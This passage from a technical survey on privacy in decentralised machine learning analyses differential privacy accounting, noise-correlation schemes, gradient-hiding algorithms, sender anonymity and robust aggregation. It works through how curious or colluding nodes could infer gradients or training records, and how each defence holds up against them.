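Suppose a node's gradient stays the same for 100 rounds and the node adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 each time. An attacker who recovers all 100 noisy gradients can average them, which reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√100 = 0.1. In the earlier logistic regression example, the patient's bias gradient was −0.6 and the entries in their record were between 0 and 1. The attacker could learn almost nothing about that record from one noisy gradient. With 100, they could divide the averaged weight gradients by the averaged bias gradient and recover each entry to within about 0.2. With 10,000 rounds, the error would fall to about 0.02.

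Privacy accounting tracks how privacy loss accumulates over rounds. For Gaussian noise, the squares of the privacy parameter μ add up, so T rounds at the same level give a total of μ√T. To offer the same protection over 100 rounds as over one, a node needs ten times as much noise in each round. Real gradients change between rounds, which makes averaging less effective at removing the noise, but the guarantee has to hold even if they stay the same.

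### Local noise and its price

In local differential privacy, each node adds enough noise to protect its own messages, so the guarantee holds against every observer, even one that reads all traffic and controls all the other nodes. The opposite extreme is central differential privacy, in which a trusted party collects the exact values and adds noise once, to the result.

The difference in accuracy is large. Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, consider n parties that want the mean of private values between 0 and 1. With the Gaussian mechanism, the mean squared error in the central model is

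2 ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²n²),

and in the local model it is n times larger. For 100 nodes with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the typical error is 0.05 in the central model and 0.48 in the local one, where always answering 0.5 would do at least as well. Some averaging protocols let the noise decay over the rounds, but according to *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), this costs accuracy, gives weak guarantees, or both.

### How the graph can help

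Local differential privacy assumes an observer that sees everything, but a node in a sparse graph sees only what its neighbours send. Network differential privacy, which Cyffers and Bellet introduced in 2022, requires the guarantee to hold only for what each node sees, with one bound for all pairs of nodes. In *Muffliato*, Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022) refine it into a pairwise version, where the bound on what node v can learn about node u's data may depend on where the two are in the graph. They suggest, for example, that a patient may trust a family doctor more than the employees of a regional agency.

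Their mechanism is simple. Each node adds Gaussian noise to its private value once, and then the nodes average repeatedly. By the time u's value reaches a distant node, averaging has mixed it with many other values and their noise. In units of μ² (the paper uses a related measure, Rényi differential privacy), the main bound on what v learns about u in T rounds is

(Δ²/σ²) Σ_w Σ_t (W^t)²_uw / Σ_k (W^t)²_kw,

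where w runs over v's neighbours, t over the rounds from 0 to T − 1, and k over all nodes. Each fraction is u's share of the squared weights in one message. If the message mixes 100 values equally, u's share is 1/100. If u is itself a neighbour of v, its first message contains only its own noisy value, so its share is 1. Direct neighbours therefore gain nothing over local privacy.

Cyffers and colleagues also bound the average loss over all nodes. This average is at most the local loss times the number of messages v receives, divided by n. For a fixed average budget, hypercubes and other expander graphs come within logarithmic factors of a trusted aggregator's accuracy. A ring does no better than local noise because it needs so many rounds. A complete graph also does no better if all nodes exchange at once, since every node then receives every noisy value directly.

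### The same noise in every message

The pairwise bound is flawed because it adds up the messages as if each contained independent noise. The nodes add noise only once, so the same noise recurs in every message. On the line M–P–Q, where every link has a weight of 1/3, the formula gives Q a third of the local loss after two messages from P. But M can isolate Q's value by the same subtraction as in the noiseless version. The result contains only Q's own noise, so Q's actual loss is the full local loss.

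The bound on the average survives, because each message can reveal at most one new combination of the noisy values. What fails is the claim that the loss falls steadily with distance. For the eight-dimensional hypercube with equal weights, the sums that an attacker can isolate, worked out earlier for plain averaging, give the true losses in exact arithmetic:

| Distance from the attacker | Nodes at that distance | Share of the local loss |
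|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 28 | 29% |
| 3 | 56 | 14% |
| 4 | 70 | 11% |
| 5 | 56 | 14% |
| 6 | 28 | 29% |
| 7 | 8 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% |

Eight messages from each neighbour are enough to reach these figures, and *Muffliato*'s stopping rule requires at least 12 rounds on this graph. The average loss is 22% of the local loss, so the network protects most nodes, but it gives no protection to the nine that are farthest away.

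In training, nodes add fresh noise in every round, and the graph protects privacy much more. If seeing one noisy gradient directly counts as a privacy loss of 1, then on the same line, an observer that reads every message for two rounds causes a loss of 2 for each of P and Q. M, which receives messages only from P, causes a loss of 1.9 for P and 0.1 for Q, because P's new noise in the second round hides Q's faint contribution. Fresh noise has the same effect as the freely changing gradients in Yan and colleagues' theorem, since it gives M more unknowns than messages.

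Bellet and colleagues turn this kind of calculation into a general method. They write everything the observer sees as AG + BZ, where G lists all nodes' gradients in all rounds, Z lists all the noise, and A and B hold the weights. The method requires a matrix C with A = BC. The privacy loss then depends on how much of a change in the gradients remains visible through B. Because the method treats all messages jointly, it accounts for repeated noise. They applied it to decentralised SGD with fresh noise on four graphs, including a 148-person Facebook network and 271 servers of the video platform PeerTube. The calculated loss was up to ten times lower than under *Muffliato*'s accounting for nodes at most two links apart, and at least a hundred times lower for nodes farther apart.

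*Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* restates the theorem behind this calculation with a narrower condition, under which each gradient may depend only on the data and on messages the observer has already seen. Ordinary decentralised training breaks this condition when the observer sees only part of the network, because nodes compute their gradients at parameters hidden from it. The budgets calculated for a single curious node are therefore not yet proven guarantees for training. Local guarantees avoid this problem because their observer sees every message and can work out every node's parameters.

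The same paper gives a condition on W under which the loss grows only as fast as with a trusted aggregator. On large rings with equal weights, the condition fails for any two nodes less than about a sixth of the way round from each other. In well-connected random graphs of 50 nodes, it held for every pair sampled. In a test on handwritten digits with 50 nodes, training matched the central baseline at ε = 2, even on a sparse graph, but on that graph it fell short at ε = 0.3. The analysis assumes an observer who reads only one node's own messages, not the separate messages that node receives from its neighbours, which fits a node behind secure aggregation better than an ordinary curious neighbour.

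### What collusion does to the bound

Cyffers and colleagues treat colluders as a single node with all their links. If any colluder is the target's neighbour, the target has only local privacy. If every honest node has a colluding neighbour, the graph gives none of them any additional privacy. The researchers estimate that a number of colluders proportional to log n can be enough for this in hypercubes and sparse random graphs, but this is too pessimistic. A colluder with d neighbours covers at most d + 1 nodes, including itself, so covering the 256 nodes of an eight-dimensional hypercube takes at least 29 colluders.

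Redrawing the graph between gradient steps spreads the risk across the nodes. In the researchers' 2,000-node random graphs, a node has a 3.7% chance of being next to one of ten colluders after each redraw. Over a long training run it will be exposed to them occasionally, whereas on a fixed graph it would be exposed always or never.

### Noise that cancels between nodes

Nodes can also coordinate their noise so that less of it reaches the final model. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method, DECOR. Each pair of neighbours exchanges a secret seed once and uses it to generate matching random numbers in each round. One neighbour adds these numbers to its clipped gradient, and the other subtracts them from its own. Each node also adds a small amount of independent noise. The shared noise protects individual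 messages but cancels in the network's mean, so only the independent noise affects the mean directly.

This resembles the masks in secure aggregation, but a node's neighbours still receive its message individually, and the masks do not have to cancel within each neighbourhood. On a sparse graph, some shared noise remains after each round of averaging. This remaining noise slows training, but its effect fades faster than the effect of independent noise.

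Let the independent noise have variance σ² and the noise on each link variance τ². Against an eavesdropper that reads every message but knows none of the seeds, the loss per round is at most

μ² = Δ² [ 1/(nσ²) + (1 − 1/n)/(σ² + aτ²) ],

where a is the graph's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected it is. The first term concerns the network's total, in which the shared noise cancels, and the second concerns everything else. In the setting that Allouah and colleagues recommend, τ² is n/a times σ². For 16 nodes, the two variances are equal if every node is linked to every other, but on a ring the shared noise needs 105 times the variance of the independent noise.

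In experiments with 16 nodes and a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy at the strictest privacy budget was almost ten percentage points lower with local noise than with central noise. DECOR came within one point of central noise on both a ring and a grid. These tests assumed an outside eavesdropper, which is a weaker adversary than a neighbour.

A curious neighbour knows the noise it shares and can subtract it. To bound what it can learn, one removes it from the graph and applies the formula to the remaining nodes, which must still be connected. Vertex connectivity is therefore the right test here, although it was the wrong one for gradient recovery. On a ring, a node's two neighbours can collude to subtract all of its shared noise. This leaves only its independent noise, which with 16 nodes has about a quarter of the standard deviation that local privacy would require.

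Drop-outs are the other weakness. If one node on a ring of 16 disappears after the others have added the noise they share with it, two large noise terms are left uncancelled, and the total noise in the remaining nodes' parameters has about 15 times its usual variance in that round. *Muffliato*'s independent noise does not have this problem. In a simulation with 1,000 nodes and a graph redrawn at every step, making 90% of the nodes unavailable at any time slowed convergence but left the privacy loss about the same.

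Sabater and colleagues address drop-outs with a protocol called INCA, in which each node cancels its own noise over time instead of relying on partners. Suppose a node's value plus a little permanent noise comes to 5.2. The node splits this into random terms that sum to 5.2, such as 2.1, −0.7, 3.0 and 0.8, and adds one to its running average in each round, so the splitting does not affect the final mean. If the node drops out just before the last round, only 0.8 is missing. The researchers found that INCA lost considerably less accuracy from drop-outs than pairwise cancellation does. However, INCA computes means, so training would have to run it again for every gradient step.

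INCA assumes that attackers know who communicated with whom, and criticises network differential privacy for assuming that they don't. The criticism applies to *Muffliato*'s results for secret random graphs, but not to its bounds for fixed graphs, which treat the graph as public. INCA itself can fail when the graph is fixed and the attackers keep observing at least two honest nodes.

### Noise that cancels over time

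A node can also correlate its noise across rounds without trusting anyone. In the simplest scheme, it adds z₁, then z₂ − z₁, then z₃ − z₂, so the noise after three rounds sums to z₃. This keeps the model accurate, but an observer who adds up the messages cancels the same noise, which is dangerous if the node uses the same record repeatedly. The best pattern therefore cancels only part of the noise, and it depends on how often the node uses each record and how the graph mixes.

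Bellet and colleagues compute such a pattern before training and call the resulting algorithm MAFALDA-SGD. They predicted house prices on the 148-node Facebook network and used each record 20 times. At a fixed budget, the algorithm lowered the test loss by 31% on average over the last 50 steps. It reached a test loss of 0.75 with half the ε. The simple scheme's test loss never fell below 6. MAFALDA-SGD still gives a local guarantee, so these gains do not depend on other nodes' behaviour.

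### Which guarantees survive a malicious node

A node's own noise protects it whatever its neighbours send. A malicious neighbour may override the node's model with planted parameters, but clipping limits the size of the gradient computed there, even if the parameters were chosen to make it very large. The privacy accounting also allows for each gradient to depend on earlier messages. An attacker gains nothing by creating extra identities, because a local guarantee already assumes that every other node is hostile.

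The other methods assume honest-but-curious nodes. They differ in how much protection remains if that assumption fails:

| Method | Observer that the guarantee covers | If all of a node's neighbours collude or cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Local noise, including MAFALDA-SGD | Reads every message | The guarantee still holds |
| *Muffliato* | Reads what one node or coalition receives | The node keeps the weaker local guarantee of its own noise |
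| DECOR | Reads every message, but lacks some of the shared seeds | Only the small independent noise remains |
| INCA | Controls some nodes and may intercept some messages | Only the small permanent noise remains |

The last column follows from how each method works. In INCA, colluders who see all of a node's incoming and outgoing messages can work out each random term and add them up. *Hiding in the Crowd* is an exception among the averaging protocols because it was designed with malicious adversaries in mind. Unless a method uses local privacy, a designer should assume that a malicious node is at least as dangerous as a colluder, and also allow for the links it might add.

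### What a budget means for an attacker

A budget translates directly into a limit on membership inference. The table assumes δ = 10⁻⁵ and an attacker that wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It gives the largest share of members that any such attack can identify:

| ε | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit if the noise is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 11% |
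| 10 | Over 99.9% | 37% |

Without noise, the attack in Touat and colleagues' experiments identified up to 92% of members at this false-alarm rate. Gaussian noise at a budget of 5 gives substantial protection, although the middle column makes that budget look worthless. The columns differ because a single pair of ε and δ describes only part of the noise's effect.

Li and colleagues therefore use f-differential privacy, which records the attacker's lowest possible miss rate for every false-alarm rate. Tracking this whole curve through training and converting it to ε only at the end gives a smaller ε for the same noise, or less noise for the same ε. They tested it on a protocol in which one model travels at random between 256 nodes and each node it visits takes noisy gradient steps. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits:

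| Graph | ε | Rényi accounting | f-differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Complete | 8 | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Complete | 10 | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| Expander | 5 | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Expander | 8 | 76.3% | 84.0% |
| Expander | 10 | 79.7% | 85.4% |

Part of the improvement came from calculating more exactly when the model first reaches a given node. On the expander at ε = 5, this change alone raised accuracy under the older accounting to 70.6%. The researchers set the noise level using the privacy loss between one chosen pair of nodes, so other pairs may have larger or smaller budgets.

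The main experiments for *Muffliato*, DECOR, MAFALDA-SGD and the f-differential privacy accounting compare calculated privacy budgets with accuracy but do not attack the trained models. Cyffers and colleagues leave attacks to future work. These experiments therefore do not measure how much a real neighbour could learn from noisy decentralised training, which may be far less than the limits above allow.

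The nearest evidence comes from inverting single gradients, where Zhu and colleagues' reconstructions failed once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.1. If a node clipped single-example gradients to a length of 1, that much noise would give a μ of 20 in one round, ten times the weakest level in the membership table. Noise that is far too weak to provide a meaningful formal guarantee can therefore still stop a particular inversion attack.

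Membership inference is harder to stop with noise than image reconstruction is. Someone reconstructing an image faces the noise in every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each has a total length of about 100, while the gradient has a length of at most 1. An attacker who already has a candidate record can compute its gradient and check only that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A hospital that chose its noise level by looking at blurred reconstructions could therefore still let anyone with a copy of a patient's scan infer whether it was used in training.

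## Hiding gradients by changing the algorithm

Noise strong enough to give a meaningful guarantee usually makes the model less accurate, so some researchers have tried to hide gradients by changing how nodes update or send their parameters. A fair test of such a method assumes that the observer knows how the method works and lacks only the values it keeps secret.

### Projecting onto an allowed set

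In Yan and colleagues' full algorithm, each node projects its parameters after every gradient step, replacing them with the nearest point in a permitted set if they lie outside it. Their Theorem 6 states that, with projection, an observer can never determine the gradients uniquely, whatever the graph, so projection would protect even a clique.

The proof treats the shift that projection causes as a second unknown input at each node. Neighbours see only the sum of this shift and the gradient step. Any path through the graph that starts at the gradient step could equally start at the shift, so the gradient step adds no disjoint path and the observer cannot isolate it.

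However, the shift is not arbitrary. Projection moves only points outside the set, and it moves them to the boundary, so if a message lies strictly inside the set, the shift was zero. Suppose the permitted range is −1 to 1, M knows that P's average was 0.9, and P sends 0.6 with η = 0.1. M can conclude that P's gradient is 3, as it could without projection. The theorem holds for a system with arbitrary shifts, but not for the algorithm itself.

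Messages on the boundary hide more, but often not much. Take a ball centred at zero, which contains all parameter vectors up to a certain length. Projecting onto it shortens a vector without changing its direction. If P's message m lies on the boundary, P's parameters before projection were s·m for some s of at least 1. With a as P's average, this gives

g_P = (a − s·m)/η.

M knows everything here except s, so it has only one unknown number even if the model has a million parameters. If a = (0.5, 0.7), m = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1, the gradient is (5 − 6s, 7 − 8s). If the true value of s is 1.25, the gradient is (−2.5, −3), whereas s = 1 would give (−1, −1).

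Yan and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge can help an observer, giving the ball as an example. They say that the messages then determine the gradient up to a constant factor. This is true if the average is zero. In general, however, s multiplies the message, not the gradient, and the two candidates above are not multiples of each other.

M can often find s as well. Wherever P's gradient is zero, the average is exactly s times the message. With sparse data such as the RCV1 news texts, M can therefore divide each entry of the average by the matching entry of the message and take the most common ratio as s.

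Wang and Poor (2022), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Inherent Privacy Protection*, point out the more basic problem that a large set gives no protection, while choosing a small one requires knowing in advance roughly where the best parameters are.

### Private step counts

Lou and colleagues combine projection with a private schedule of gradient steps. Every node averages in every round, but takes a gradient step only in certain rounds, which no other node knows. Its r-th step has size 1/r. Lou and colleagues prove that all nodes reach the best solution if each takes the same number of steps in every time window of some fixed length. This number can differ between nodes, because a node that steps half as often takes steps about twice as large.

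Their privacy argument is that an observer who knows W and sees every message still does not know whether a node took a step in a given round. Even if the observer knew this, it would not know r, so it could not convert the step into a gradient. They describe the argument as rough, and they ran no experiments.

The argument appears to overlook that the observer can count P's steps, though this is an inference from the algorithm. Suppose P's gradient stays at 3, and over six rounds M subtracts P's next value from P's average and gets 0, 3, 0, 1.5, 0 and 1. The non-zero results must be P's first, second and third steps. Multiplying them by 1, 2 and 3 respectively gives P's gradient, 3, each time.

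Lou and colleagues concede that an observer can discover step sizes in earlier algorithms where nodes step at random times and do not project. They contrast these with their own fixed schedule, but an observer can count steps just as easily under a fixed schedule.

M's count is too low if a node takes a step with a gradient of exactly zero, which happens with the hinge loss when the node's example is already well classified. M then underestimates the gradient's length but still gets its direction. An observer who joins late can estimate r from how often the node steps, since the convergence proof requires a steady rate.

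The idle rounds may even help an observer who does not know W. In those rounds, P's next value is an exact weighted average of its inputs, with no gradient term. If M sees all the inputs and the model has many parameters, one idle round is usually enough to solve for P's weights.

### Private random step sizes

Wang and Poor make the step sizes themselves random and secret. Instead of sending everyone the same parameters, node j sends node i the message

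W_ij θ_j − b_ij Λ_j g_j,

where Λ_j contains a separate random step size for each parameter. The random shares b_ij are non-negative and sum to one over the neighbours and node j itself. Each node adds up the messages it receives, together with its own share, to get its new parameters. Nodes send no more messages than before, and the messages are no longer. Wang and Poor prove that training still converges if the expected step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and are nearly equal across nodes.

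Their privacy theorem limits how accurately an observer can estimate one entry of the gradient in one round. It assumes that the entry is uniformly distributed between −κ and κ, and its step size between zero and twice the mean step size. For κ = 5, they calculate a mean squared error of at least 0.46. Someone who saw no messages and always guessed zero would have an error of 8.33. Under the same assumptions, a direct calculation gives a lowest achievable error of 1.14, so seeing the product of step size and gradient reduces the error by 86%.

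The protection depends on how widely the step sizes vary relative to their average. Wang and Poor suggest that a larger average step gives more protection, but an observer who knows the average can rescale the product to cancel its effect. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number also preserves its signs and zeros, so an observer can still tell which words occur in a language model's training text even when the step sizes are random.

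In the main test, five nodes trained a network of 1.7 million parameters on handwritten digits. An eavesdropper that read every message and used Zhu and colleagues' inversion method recovered an image from ordinary decentralised SGD but failed against the new algorithm. The new algorithm also gave slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. Adding enough noise to make the recovered images unrecognisable instead reduced accuracy on images not used in training from 98.8% to 9.9%, no better than guessing.

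But the step sizes in this test varied far less than the theorem assumes. In round k they were (1 − ϱ/k)/k, with ϱ random between 0 and 1. By round 100, an observer would know each step size to within 1%.

The shares b_ij then provide most of the protection, but two colluding neighbours can bypass them. Suppose node j holds (1, 2), its gradient is (3, −1) and its step size is close to 0.1. Two neighbours each have a weight of 0.2 and receive shares of 0.5 and 0.1. Their messages are (0.05, 0.45) and (0.17, 0.41). Subtracting the first from the second cancels the parameters and leaves (0.12, −0.04), which is a multiple of the gradient. If the weights differ, the colluders first divide each message by its weight.

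Wang and Poor do not discuss this subtraction, but it follows directly from their formula. It gives the gradient's direction, which is enough for the division that recovers inputs to a linear layer and for inversion methods that compare only directions. Late in a run like the one they tested, any two neighbours of the target could get the direction of its gradient, even in the eight-dimensional hypercube, where ordinary decentralised SGD requires five colluders.

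### Rounding the messages

Nodes often round (quantise) their messages to reduce traffic. This also hides some detail, but ordinary rounding hides little unless the learning rate is tiny. If P rounds its messages to four decimal places and the learning rate η is 0.1, the gradient that M recovers is wrong by less than 0.001. With the same rounding and a learning rate of 0.00001, the error could be several units.

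Random rounding can hide more. Suppose a node reports a value x between −0.1 and 0.1 as 1 with probability 0.25 + x, as −1 with probability 0.25 − x, and otherwise as 0. The average report is 2x, so the receiver can halve the reports to estimate x. One report reveals little, because the probability of any given report varies by a factor of at most about 2.3 across the possible values of x.

*Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoff with f-Differential Privacy* (2023) examines an earlier method that also sends one of three values. In that method, a report of zero fully protects the value, but any other report has no differential privacy guarantee. The paper's own version guarantees differential privacy for all three reports, and sending more zeros improves privacy and reduces traffic.

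Privacy loss also adds up over rounds. In *TernaryVote* (2024), where participants send such reports for a majority vote, the bound on the privacy loss μ grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as with Gaussian noise. The paper also warns that with few participants, the settings that give more privacy can ruin convergence. Random rounding with a formal guarantee is therefore best seen as another form of noise.

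Wang and Başar proposed quantisation as a privacy method for decentralised training in a 2023 paper cited by *Differentially Private Distributed Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Quantized Communication* (2024). *Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization* (2026) combines convergence to the best solution with a (0, δ) guarantee that holds over unlimited rounds. Because ε = 0, the strength of the guarantee depends entirely on how small δ is in practice. At δ = 0.1, an attacker that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 11% of members, but at δ = 0.9 it could identify up to 91%.

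### Splitting the model

A node can also send each neighbour only part of its model. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* reports that an attacker could still reconstruct recognisable photographs when nodes sent the eighth of their parameters with the largest gradients, but could recover only blurred images when they sent a random eighth. In a separate test, sending a random eighth lowered accuracy by 16.9 percentage points.

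The paper's system, Shatter, avoids this loss by sending every part of a node's parameters to some other participant. Each node runs several virtual nodes, splits its parameters at random into equal chunks and gives one chunk to each virtual node. The virtual nodes exchange chunks over a random graph that changes every round, and pass the chunks they receive to the nodes that run them. Other participants do not know which node runs which virtual node.

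The privacy theorems show that using more virtual nodes makes it less likely that anyone receives a whole model, and reduces the expected number of parameters one node receives from another. With 100 nodes and eight links per virtual node, that expected share falls only from 8.1% of the model with one virtual node to 7.7% with 16. The main change is that an observer gets scattered pieces instead of an occasional whole model. Another theorem bounds how much the received parameters reveal about the missing ones, not how much they reveal about the training data.

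The measured protection was much better than these theorems suggest. With 16 virtual nodes on CIFAR-10, the chance that the membership attack ranked a random member above a random non-member fell from 88% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The share of chunks that an attacker could match to the right training set fell from 36.5% to 2.5%. Average model accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.3%, probably because the models mixed better. In a comparison against eight virtual nodes, *Muffliato* barely reduced membership inference at low noise, and at high noise it stopped learning on CIFAR-10 after 12 rounds.

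Nodes held very uneven mixes of classes, so part of the drop in membership inference may again come from hiding classes. The attackers also filled in missing parameters with the previous round's average model, and an attack designed for chunks might do better.

If a node trains on one example, a neighbour can work out missing gradients in a fully connected first layer from the ones it receives. The gradient for each weight is a factor for the neuron times one input value, so the gradients for any two inputs have the same ratio at every neuron. If one neuron's gradients for two inputs are 2 and 6, and another neuron's gradient for the first input is 5, its gradient for the second must be 15. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, a random sixteenth of the weights includes about 60 for each input, which is easily enough to fill in the rest. When nodes have just started from the same model, one chunk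 could therefore reveal the whole example. Shatter's inversion tests do not cover this case because they used a convolutional network and 16 photographs per node.

With 16 virtual nodes and six links each, a node sends about 2.2 times as many parameters as in ordinary decentralised SGD, and about 35 times as many messages. The analysis assumes that nodes do not collude. Colluders could pool their chunks, and if all the other nodes colluded, splitting would give no protection.

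### Changing the graph

Shatter's changing graph is itself also a defence. Yan and colleagues conjecture that their privacy results still hold on changing graphs if connectivity stays above one in every round. The six-node ring with an added link, described earlier, is a counterexample, because a network could use that graph in every round.

Changing neighbours at random each round makes exact recovery by one passive node very unlikely. In a network of 256 nodes with eight random neighbours each, the chance that an observer receives from both a given node and all that node's other neighbours in the same round is less than one in a trillion. But after 100 rounds, the observer has a 96% chance of having received that node's model at least once, which is enough for membership inference. The network also needs a way to generate the graphs. Shatter's experiments use a central coordinator, although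 the nodes could use a decentralised service instead.

### Hiding the sender

*UnlinkableDFL* (Feng, Grübl and colleagues, 2026) hides which node sent a message. Nodes split their updates into packets of equal size and pass them through other nodes, which act as relays. Layers of encryption reveal to each relay only where to send a packet next. Relays shuffle packets, delay them at random and add dummy packets. The final recipient averages the pieces without knowing which nodes sent them.

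Their theorem bounds the chance that a passive observer of the network links a packet to its sender:

p ≤ γ · 2^(−H) · O^(−h).

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the route in bits, O is the number of packets that a relay shuffles together, and h is the smallest number of shuffles hidden from the observer. γ is the largest number of possible packet histories that lead back to any one sender. Since γ can grow with O, shuffling more packets does not necessarily lower the bound. The theorem also assumes perfect shuffling and no timing clues, so the researchers present it as a guide to choosing settings rather than a full proof of anonymity.

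They tested it with an attacker that combined routes, timing and traffic volume in a network of 32 nodes:

| Setting | Senders identified | Random guess | Computing time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 99% | 8% | 6.6 s |
| One hop | 100% | 25% | 9.5 s |
| Several hops, no dummy packets | 10% | 8% | 9.7 s |
| Several hops, no random delay | 6% | 8% | 296.7 s |
| Full system | 8% | 8% | 14.2 s |

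Removing the delay made relays flood the network with dummy packets. In the full system, relaying did not measurably affect accuracy, but rounds took 40.5 seconds instead of 6.3, and each node sent about 60 megabytes per round instead of 12.

This protects against someone watching the network, but a neighbour reads the contents. Feng and colleagues gave a curious recipient one full update from each node as a reference, then had it match later pieces to their senders by comparing values. When nodes sent full updates, it identified 95–99% of senders if their data was uneven and about 44% if it was nearly even. With the most uneven data, sending only a tenth of each update reduced the share identified from 97% to 52%.

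Hiding the sender also does not obscure the data. If a recipient can reconstruct a patient's scan, the patient loses privacy even when nobody knows which hospital sent the update.

### Uncertain gradients and exposed records

Messages can expose a training example even if they do not uniquely determine the gradient computed from it. Wang and Poor's bound is a stricter standard than non-uniqueness because it limits how accurately an observer can estimate each entry of the gradient. But the bound applies to each entry separately, while a single training example affects many entries.

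Suppose a node trains on one example, the first layer is fully connected, and the step sizes vary as widely as the theorem assumes. Two colluding neighbours subtract their messages as above. For each neuron, they divide the difference for one input's weight by the difference for the bias. Each quotient is the input times the ratio of two random step sizes, so the colluders learn little from a single neuron.

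However, such a ratio is as likely to be above 1 as below it, so the median over all neurons is close to the true input. With 1,000 active neurons, the typical error is about 3%. The colluders can repeat this for every input and recover the whole record from one round of messages, even though every entry of the gradient remains uncertain and the theorem's bound holds.

Even an exactly recovered gradient may reveal little if it averages over a large batch. Uniqueness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a serious leak. Differential privacy, by contrast, would limit what the colluders could learn even from a median over a thousand neurons.

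## Limiting a malicious node's influence without exposing honest nodes

The defences described so far mostly hide honest nodes' messages. They do little about false messages from a malicious node, which can take over a neighbour's model or make it memorise the neighbour's data. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far false messages can move the result. However, such rules usually have to compare individual messages, which secure aggregation hides and noise distorts. They can also keep a node's model more closely fitted to its own data, so its messages reveal more about that data.

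### Trimming and clipping

Suppose node P on a torus has one parameter, with the value 1. Its three honest neighbours send 0, 1.5 and 2, and its malicious neighbour M sends 10. The plain average of all five values is 2.9, and M could have moved it to any value by sending a different number.

With a trimmed mean, P drops the q largest and q smallest values it receives for each parameter, where q is the number of malicious neighbours it expects, and averages the rest with its own. If q is 1, P drops 10 and 0 and gets 1.5, but this also removes an honest value. The rule fails if most of P's neighbours are malicious.

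He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, pull distant messages closer instead of dropping them. (Researchers call nodes that may send anything "Byzantine".) If m_i is node i's own model after its gradient step, the rule is

θ_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij [m_i + clip(m_j − m_i, τ_i)], where clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) z.

If a neighbour's parameters are farther than the radius τ_i from node i's own, node i moves them towards its own until they are exactly τ_i away. With a radius of 1, P treats M's 10 as a 2 and leaves the other values unchanged, which gives an average of 1.3, compared with 1.125 for the honest values alone. Whatever M sends, P's average stays between 0.9 and 1.3.

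The weight that neighbours give malicious nodes matters more than the number of malicious nodes. In He and colleagues' analysis, the error that attackers cause grows with δ/γ², where δ is the largest total weight that any honest node gives to malicious neighbours and γ measures how quickly the honest nodes would reach agreement without them.

No rule can guarantee that honest nodes find the correct average on a poorly connected graph. Suppose a large group of nodes all hold 0 and have only two links out, one to another honest group and one to a malicious node that imitates a whole group. If one outside group appears to hold 0 and the other 1, the nodes cannot tell which is real, so the correct average could be 0 or 0.5.

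### Attacks that seek data

Clipping restricts the override attack, in which M replaces P's whole model with planted parameters. On a torus with equal weights, M can move P's average by at most a fifth of the clipping radius per round. M can push in the same direction every round, but P's honest neighbours pull P back. If their models stay fixed, P's model settles a third of the radius away from theirs. If three of P's four neighbours are malicious, their push is stronger than the honest neighbour's pull, and P's model drifts without limit.

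Planted parameters usually differ from an ordinary model by much more than neighbouring models differ from each other late in training, so a well-chosen clipping radius should block a crude override attack. Pasquini and colleagues say that robust aggregation hampers this attack but cannot fully prevent it. But the experiment they cite tests clipping against a different attack, the echo attack, in which the attacker returns the victim's own contribution.

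Clipping is a poor defence against echoes. An unchanged echo is at distance zero from the victim's model, so clipping leaves it intact at any radius. Clipping may shorten an exaggerated echo, but the echo still pushes the victim away from its other neighbours. On a torus of 36 nodes training on CIFAR-10, Pasquini and colleagues found that clipping tended to make the attack more effective. They explain that clipping reduces what a node learns from others, so its model retains more information about its own data.

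He et al. compare their clipping rule with an ideal in which each honest node reassigns to itself the weight it gave to malicious neighbours. On a torus with one malicious neighbour, this raises the victim's own weight from 1/5 to 2/5, the same increase as if that neighbour had echoed the victim's message unchanged. So even if clipping worked perfectly, the victim's messages would reveal more than they would without the attacker.

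Clipping can also help a passive observer. In the three-node network without the link from Q to M, M could not determine P's gradient because Q's value could be anything. If P clips with a radius of 1, Q can move P's result by at most 0.2, because P gives Q a weight of 0.2. In the earlier example, where P holds 1, M holds 0 and P next sends 0.6, M can then conclude that P's gradient is between −1 and 3. A smaller radius would narrow this range. To calculate the range, M needs to know the radius or an upper limit on it.

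### Choosing the radius

A large clipping radius gives attackers more influence, while a small one leaves each node training almost alone. The radius in He and colleagues' proof depends on which neighbours are malicious, which no node knows. In practice, they set it from the distances to a node's closest neighbours, and they report that this worked well and that small changes to the radius made little difference. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), however, calls the radius a very sensitive parameter and notes that the effect of clipping too little is unclear.

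Rules that discard distant models can isolate nodes even when nobody is attacking. He et al. tested two groups of nodes, each fully connected internally and joined to the other by a single link. One group held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. With a trimmed mean, nodes in the first group treated the second group's models as outliers and reached only 50% accuracy. Two other robust rules did no better, while clipping matched the accuracy of plain averaging.

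In another test, both groups had similar photographs. With a trimmed mean, averaging the models within each group gave a model with over 80% accuracy, but averaging across both groups gave one below 30% because the groups had settled on different solutions. He and colleagues did not measure leakage. However, membership inference works best when nodes are far from consensus, so a rule that keeps the groups' models apart probably exposes more of their data.

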